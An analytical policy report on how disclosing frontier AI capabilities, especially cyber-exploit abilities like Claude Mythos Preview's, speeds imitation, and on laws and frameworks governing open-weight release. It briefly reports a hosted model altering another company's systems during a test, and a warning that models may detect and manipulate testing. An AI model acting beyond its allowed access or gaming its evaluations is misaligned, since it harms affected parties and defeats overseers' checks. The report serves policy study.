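Cottier also estimated that, if OpenAI had not published the papers, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is an informed guess, but it's one of the few attempts to put a number on the effect. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, though Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, recalled that GPT-3 added an organisational push.

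Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind published Gopher nine months late, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. He thought both delays probably slowed their spread significantly.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and published charts showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each problem. It kept the algorithm, the practice problems and the size of the model secret. It published a few complete examples of the reasoning but otherwise showed outsiders only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

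DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the o1 preview. It published R1, with weights and a paper on the method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics contest, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1. Alibaba and Google had also released reasoning models by the end of December 2024.

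There is good evidence that DeepSeek was already working in this direction. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said after R1 came out that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

But a company in DeepSeek's position could learn from OpenAI's charts what it would most have wanted to know, which was whether this kind of training would keep bringing gains as it spent more. Ten weeks is very little time to start a research programme from nothing, but probably enough to move people and chips to one already under way. The dates don't prove either explanation, since they would be the same if DeepSeek had planned to release its model that winter anyway. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which is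 a third possibility.

Later imitators had a much easier time because DeepSeek had published both the method and the weights. They no longer had to infer anything from OpenAI's charts.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

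According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model's release. Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start, began with about 50 partners. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

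Despite the restrictions, a small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos in April without permission, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg.

Anthropic disclosed how it had used the model. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They had it rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, gave each copy of the model a different file, and had another copy check the reports. Anyone could try the same procedure with another model, but it is simple enough that a competent attacker would probably have thought of it anyway.

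Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws because over 99% had no fix yet. For some, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

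Perhaps the most useful remark for a rival was that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. The abilities had emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Other developers can infer that they should expect the same from their own models. But they were all working on those improvements already, so they would presumably have found this out soon anyway.

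### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend since early 2025 would have reached around November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

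The researchers were less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

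Fixing the flaws has gone slowly. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports on the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, separate from its partners' work. By then the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those it rated as serious, and 90.6% were real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

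The model finds possible flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. That share may be low partly because some reports were only days old and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without saying so.

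The security expert Bruce Schneier, unimpressed by the figures in May, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The hashes address part of this objection, since they prevent Anthropic from quietly changing its account of a flaw later, but they don't help anyone judge now how serious the unpublished flaws are. Epoch AI's comparison is better evidence on that point because it uses benchmarks from many organisations. It supports Anthropic's claims about building exploits more than its claims about finding flaws.

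### The models that followed

GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. OpenAI must have trained most of it before Anthropic's announcement, so it is a clear case of parallel development. It is weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, however.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that in June the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos. It also reports that around the same time Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, predicted that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year. These statements show that other companies were trying to match Anthropic's models, or at least saw publicity value in mentioning them, but they don't show when the work began.

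In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models, scoring 32% on an exploit-building test where they averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had written that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

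### Measuring the open-closed lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), contains the most careful public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in hacking ability. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the hosted models that had performed about as well.

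It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that normally require a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attacked the network ten times.

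| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| 32-step attack | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months from the results for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's American evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), supports the shorter estimate because it also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

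The open-weight models were cheaper to run as well. One attempt at the long attack cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks to run it on. When a model got stuck, the testers also couldn't always tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that the measurement can't be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had improved unusually fast.

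### How much the announcements sped up imitation

Nobody can rerun 2026 without Anthropic's announcement, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence.

Much of that evidence suggests that other developers would soon have developed similar capabilities anyway. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 in four months, although Anthropic had not presented Opus 4.6 as a breakthrough in hacking and in March had described it as far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Evidently rivals don't need a dramatic demonstration to follow quickly. Progress was also fast across the field. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reported that other companies were already developing similar products.

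GLM-5.3 provides some evidence on the other side. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models follow the trend four to seven months late, an open-weight model should match it 11 to 14 months after April, in the spring of 2027 or a little later. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in one of Anthropic's exploit-building tests after less than five months. But on the broader set of cyber benchmarks Barry used, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, about where the trend would put it. So it seems to have caught up unusually fast mainly in exploit-building, the ability Anthropic had publicised.

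This could be because the announcement showed Z.ai where to direct its training. It could also be because Z.ai had already chosen to work on security, or had learned from Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges. New public benchmarks for exploit-building also appeared that spring and gave every developer a target. The ranges are wide, and GLM-5.3 was well behind on another exploit test.

The announcement probably brought the first comparable open-weight model forward by weeks or a few months. An effect much larger than the six months Cottier estimated for GPT-3 seems unlikely, because in 2020 DeepMind and Google still doubted that large language models were worth the money, and by 2026 no leading developer did. Internal records would be better evidence than release dates. The announcement mattered little if Z.ai was already planning in March to train on exploits, but a lot if it changed its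 plans in the second week of April.

### Whether silence would have been safer

Anthropic could have said nothing about Mythos Preview and used it privately. Rivals would have had one less reason to train their models to build exploits, and criminals would have heard less about what AI could do for them.

But Anthropic could hardly have kept the secret while using the model much. About 50 organisations were running it, and the maintainers of hundreds of projects were receiving unusually large numbers of good bug reports, so someone would have talked or guessed. And GPT-5.5 would have shown much of the same ability within weeks.

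Silence would also have left defenders outside the project without a warning. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argues that even if the model was not a great leap, it made people notice changes that were already happening. Anthropic reports that the project prompted many other organisations to check their own software with publicly available models. One of these models, Opus 4.7, helped customers of its Claude Security service fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the service's first three weeks.

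For Mythos Preview, then, silence would probably have been worse, but that isn't true in every case. A warning about hacking is valuable because software companies can act on it within weeks. When OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper, no comparable group urgently needed to know. The case for delay is even stronger for an ability that helps people make pathogens, since defenders can't respond as quickly. A developer could tell health authorities about such a model privately and leave the details out of its launch post.

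### Choosing what to disclose, and when

Testing a model cannot establish how rivals will react to it, but before an announcement the developer can decide how much to reveal and check whether defenders will have enough time.

A developer can disclose that a model has an ability without giving its scores, give the scores without the training method, or describe the method without revealing the flaws the model has found. Each further detail lets outsiders check more, but it also helps imitators. Anthropic revealed a great deal about the results and the procedure, very little about the training, and almost nothing about unfixed flaws. That seems reasonable, since the flaws were the part an attacker could have used immediately.

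The time is harder to get right. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, defenders can expect 120 to 210 days before one has a similar ability. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days per flaw, so at the short end of that range, defenders could run out of time even if someone reported every flaw on the first day. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, about 20 weeks after the announcement. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after about the middle of April could still have been within its 135 days then, and Anthropic reported most flaws later than that.

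Anthropic could have shared the model with maintainers before telling the public about it. It could also have paid for more people to check and repair the flaws, since a shortage of those people was the bottleneck. Either would have helped defenders more than keeping the scores secret for a few more weeks.

Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw in software that users haven't yet updated. Firefox's developers publish changes to the source code before the updated browser reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore need to plan for the time it takes to deliver an update as well as to write it.

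## What laws and company rules require before release

In the cases so far, developers mostly decided for themselves what to check before a release. Laws and voluntary agreements now affect some of those decisions, but no law or agreement in force in Europe or the United States requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before publishing weights.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
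|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025 | Only on signatories |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| US government review before release | Follows an executive order of 2 June 2026 | No |
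| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No |
| China's export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft of 16 October 2026 | Not yet |

### The EU's duties and the open-source exemption

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

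A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic technical information, doesn't have to meet the first two requirements. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so in principle the most dangerous open-weight models get the same scrutiny as hosted ones.

In practice a lot depends on how the Act identifies these models. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for estimating that number is

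operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion weights for each token. By this estimate, a model of that design would cross the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text even for a leading developer. A model could therefore be among the best at writing exploits and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities, but if it does so after the weights are out, it is too late to affect the decision to release them.

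The code of practice explains how a provider can meet the systemic-risk duties. A signatory decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, assesses the model before putting it on the market, and goes ahead only if the risk is below that level. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by launch day, though a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. This delay is reasonable for a hosted model, because the office can still ask for changes after reading the report, but if the weights are published, people could have been downloading the model for three weeks by then.

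The code has a shorter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of dangerous ability, raise no new kinds of risk, and have no known differences that would make it riskier. The signatory can then skip some of the work, including outside evaluation. This is sensible for a minor update to a hosted model, but a developer should not be able to use this route to publish the weights of a model it had previously only hosted, since publication lets anyone remove the safeguards. The code lists the release strategy as a source of risk, which supports this reading.

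Otherwise the code makes few distinctions between the two kinds of release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that because open-weight models are difficult to monitor, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream companies. One clause explicitly ends a signatory's duty to protect a model's weights from theft once the signatory publishes them.

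### What the Commission could recall

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a date unchanged by a recent amendment that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and ask for access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, summary of *Article 92*). It can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, text of *Article 93*). Providers that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

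For a hosted model, recall would look much like the shutdown of Fable 5. Its meaning is less clear for weights that people have downloaded. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that has published weights can stop supplying them itself, but it can't recall the downloaded copies in any of these ways.

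At most, the Commission could reasonably expect the developer to take down its downloads, ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, stop serving the model and warn the users it knows about. That might be worth doing, because many European companies would stop using a model that the Commission had declared unsafe. But Article 93 applies to providers, so it does not by itself oblige a company that has downloaded the model to delete its copy, and it would not stop somebody who wants to use the model for a crime.

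Tse and colleagues explain that, under the Act, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its abilities or systemic risk. In principle, that could include someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, though such people often use pseudonyms and may live outside Europe.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, as quoted in a Chinese business report, Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A regulator that learns of an incident this way can still restrict a hosted model, but it would be too late to withdraw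 open weights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also follow their framework, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

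The law doesn't specify which results should prevent a release. Publishing weights counts as a release, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, but the law doesn't set a separate standard for weights. A developer could publish a careful account of why it thought the risk acceptable, upload the model the same day, and still comply.

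An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It initially required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which alarmed people who publish weights. Its sponsors narrowed the requirement to copies the developer controls, so developers could comply, but it no longer covered the copies that are hardest to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

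New York's RAISE Act will add little to what developers must do before release. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been the closest thing in American law to a safety test for published weights. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The final version requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A fast report is useful if somebody can still change the model, and otherwise it may at least warn potential victims.

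### The White House review and the Accord

Federal checks are voluntary for developers. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of advanced models before release, which Fortune (2026) described as a collaboration with American companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but the signed version gives it 30, according to PPC Land.

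In August, three people familiar with the plan told POLITICO that the review would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The review would therefore cover only models that a company could still switch off, and would exempt open-weight models even though nobody can withdraw them after release. One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models were less capable than the best American hosted ones, and officials were mainly worried about new cyber abilities. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nine days after that report.

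*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after a testing firm mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption for open-weight models would free the successor from government review, even though publishing weights is harder to reverse than hosting a model. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

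The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of a developer's work. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
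- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives all the reports.

Under the accord between the White House and major AI developers, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January. Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The President called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

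No Chinese developer signed the accord, and every signatory except Anthropic has published the weights of at least one model. None of the four layers is specific to open weights, but the accord makes no exception for open-weight releases. An auditor at Meta could therefore ask whether, before publishing a model, staff had trained a copy of it for misuse. The accord doesn't require this, though, and the monitoring in the first layer can't continue once the weights are published.

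### Why export law reaches hosted models more easily

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export law and depended on Anthropic's control of both models. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work for published weights only at the right "chokepoints".

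The Commerce Department had previously advised that letting foreign customers use software over the internet, without downloading it, was not an export of the software. Applying export controls to a hosted model was therefore legally questionable, even if it was easy to enforce. Downloading published weights abroad looks much more like an export, but American regulations mostly exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain freely.

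The department could narrow that exclusion, as it has for some encryption software. It did not do so in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. It thus reflected the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what open models already pose. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

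By the summer of 2026, some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in response to the alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. More than 230 technology companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter against broad restrictions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that export controls on models fail to achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences.

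### China's rules and its draft export controls

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, whether the model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues describe them as concerned mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers particular to advanced models. A company that runs a chatbot in China therefore has to meet obligations that do little to establish whether its model's weights are safe to publish. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued non-binding guidance recommending that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell people who download a model about its risks, though criminals can ignore such prohibitions.

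The draft export controls of October 2026 would affect open releases more directly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

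In June, the United States cut off access to a hosted model. China's rules would do nearly the reverse, leaving hosted access alone and controlling the transfer of the model itself. If the final rules require a licence before a Chinese company first posts a listed model's weights, officials could object while there was still time to prevent the release. They might use that power more to protect China's technological lead than to protect anyone's safety, although the commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one aim. The exemption for public technology also reflects the fact that controlling GLM-5.3 now would be useless.

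### What developers require of themselves

Few developers have written a separate standard for releasing weights. Anthropic doesn't publish weights, and its policy addresses how to protect them from theft. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same capability levels for all models, although Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

OpenAI also applied its usual "High" threshold to gpt-oss, but it tested copies trained for misuse, which made the test stricter. A hosted model that reaches High can still be released with strong safeguards. An open-weight model would soon lose those safeguards, so the policy seems to effectively rule out publishing the weights of a model that reaches High.

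Meta's February 2025 framework barred the release of any model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, whether as a hosted service or with open weights. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against this framework when it released the model that spring. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in a more recent framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped.

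The clearest separate standard is the one that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot don't appear to have published anything similar.) It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, if the risk is acceptable even for copies that others have modified for misuse |
| Yellow | Restricts or stages access, for example by hosting the model or admitting only vetted researchers |
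| Red | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before publication. They explain that it isn't enough to ask what an ordinary user could do with the weights, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and share the result for unskilled users to download. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they can offer only "ecosystem-level responses", such as action by the sites that host copies.

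The framework has no numerical limits, and developers place a model in a zone by "holistic judgment". The same kind of answer frustrated METR when it asked OpenAI where High begins. Tse and colleagues also present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access, saying that Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If those evaluations included training a copy for misuse, Z.ai has not published the results. Outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 would have been green or yellow under the framework, which Z.ai later helped to write.

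### Proposals for releasing in tiers

In a report published by the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues say developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Under their proposal, most models would remain freely available. For a model above some danger threshold, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet their users. Or it could offer a sandbox, where researchers experiment with the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights.

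A sandbox seems much safer than giving laboratories restricted access to the weights. Meta tried something like the latter with LLaMA, and the weights were on 4chan within about a week. A stricter programme could demand better security from each laboratory, but one leak would still make the weights public. A sandbox keeps the model hosted, though it rules out some research that needs the complete weights.

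Özcan and colleagues would give government AI safety institutes the main role in setting the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long. They want the institutes to coordinate across borders, since people can download a model anywhere. They also accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

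One objection is that rules like these would heavily burden open developers. Just Security published an argument that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse. Such checks would be a serious burden for a university or a small company. Tiered rules can avoid much of this burden by applying only to models near the frontier, and Tse and colleagues propose lighter checks for models well below the frontier. But for a strong model, checking users is the purpose of the rule, because a developer cannot keep dangerous users out while letting everyone download anonymously.

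A second objection is that the safeguards a review approves are pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can respond when this happens. A better answer is to review the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The hardest objection to answer is that national rules won't work if foreign rivals ignore them. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. MacCarthy would therefore require any model sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, to pass safety checks, and ban those that fail. Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies would have to comply. MacCarthy compares this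 to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns.

This could keep a banned model out of most American businesses, and make a very large one harder to run. It would do much less about small models, file-sharing networks or the hijacked cloud computers that attackers already use. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign facilities and wants an agreement with China. Access to the American market might be useful leverage in negotiating one.

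Without such an agreement, the effect of a national rule depends on which country's companies publish the strongest open-weight models. While the strongest one for hacking is Chinese, stopping an American company from publishing a weaker model protects hardly anybody. The same rule could matter a great deal if Meta or OpenAI were about to publish a model stronger than any already available to download.

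## How frequent releases change the case for checking first

None of these rules specifies how much more carefully a developer should check each model if it releases twelve a year instead of two. Simple arithmetic can help, but nobody has measured most of the inputs, so those below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### How long a flaw stays in use

If a flaw in a model causes harm at a steady rate, the total harm is roughly the daily rate times the number of days people use the model. If a developer hosts the model, finds the flaw after 10 days and takes one more day to remove it, the flaw does harm for 11 days. In published weights that people use for three years, the same flaw does harm for 1,095 days, about 100 times as long.

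Better monitoring widens the gap between hosted and open-weight models. If the developer of the hosted model finds the flaw in two days instead of ten, the exposure falls from 11 days to three. The developer of the open-weight model may find the flaw just as quickly but can do little about the copies.

The factor of 100 is probably too high, because other developers catch up. If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model six months later, withholding the first model would have protected almost nobody from then on, so its release accounts for only about 180 days of exposure. That is still 16 times as long as for the hosted model.

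The rate of harm is also unlikely to be steady. Criminals may need months to build tools around a new open-weight model, so the harm could start slowly and then grow. With a hosted model, most of the harm might come from a single conversation before the developer fixes it.

### How misses add up over a year

Suppose each release has a 1% chance of containing a grave flaw that the developer's checks miss, and one miss doesn't make another more likely. With n releases a year, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column shows the chance per release that would keep the yearly chance at 1%.

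| Releases a year | Yearly chance of a miss, at 1% per release | Chance per release needed for 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 0.08% |
| 15 (about Anthropic's pace in 2026) | 14.0% | 0.07% |

A developer that goes from two releases a year to twelve therefore has to cut its miss rate to a sixth to keep its yearly risk of a miss from rising. To show with 95% confidence, from its record alone, that it had reached 0.08%, it would need more than 3,500 releases in a row without a miss, which would take about 300 years.

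The average number of days of harm from a year's releases is the number of misses multiplied by the days of exposure per miss. Twelve hosted releases cause 12 × 1% × 11, or 1.3 days. Two open-weight releases cause 2 × 1% × 1,095, or 22 days. Even if only the first 180 days count, the open-weight releases cause 3.6 days. On these numbers, a developer that publishes weights twice a year has more reason to check each release than one that updates a hosted model every month.

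### Where this arithmetic misleads

Misses are not independent, because a developer usually tests all its models in much the same way. Suppose the 1% is instead the chance that its tests have a blind spot that hides the same flaw in every model. The yearly chance of a miss is then 1% whether the developer releases two models or twelve, but if the blind spot exists, all twelve models have the flaw. Running the same tests more carefully wouldn't help much, but an outside tester with different methods might.

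This could realistically happen. The software settings that made GLM-5.3 look almost harmless in Japan's first tests could have done the same to later models of similar design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model with that ability might pass a whole set of tests at once.

The chance of a miss also depends on how much each release changes the model. A release that adds no new ability adds little risk of misuse. If a developer divides a year's progress into twelve small updates instead of two large ones, each might carry a sixth of the risk of a large one, and the yearly total would stay at about 2%. Small updates could even be safer for a hosted model, since the developer can watch each one in use before releasing the next.

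But developers can't easily tell in advance which updates are small. OpenAI expected its April 2025 changes to GPT-4o to be subtle, but they caused harm through the model's manner rather than any new ability. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on an exploit-writing test, though both use the same base model. A developer needs at least a quick round of tests to find out whether an update is minor.

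### The value of waiting

Checking a model first usually means releasing it later, and economists have studied when such a delay is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building now rules out preserving the land later, whereas an owner who waits can still do either and may by then know more about what the land is worth. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

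The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic material. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it after a wait is worth 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, an owner who has to choose without knowing should keep the forest, for an average of 190. An owner who finds out first would keep it if it has the material and clear it if it doesn't, for an average of 230, so the information is worth 40.

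Cost-benefit analysts often leave out the value of waiting for information by replacing an uncertain benefit with its average. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to having done this. Even an owner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about averages should wait if the information is worth more than what is lost by delaying.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Let B be what the developer and its users gain if it releases now instead of after a delay. The model has a hidden flaw with probability p, and releasing it unrepaired causes an irreversible loss L. If the developer waits, it will find any flaw and can repair it. Releasing now gains B but carries an expected loss of pL, so the developer should release now only if B is greater than pL.

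If B = 1, p = 5% and L = 50, then pL is 2.5, and waiting is better by 1.5 on average. If the developer can recover from the flaw and lose only 0.5, then pL is 0.025, and releasing at once is better. Even if the flaw were certain, the developer would lose only half as much from it as from waiting.

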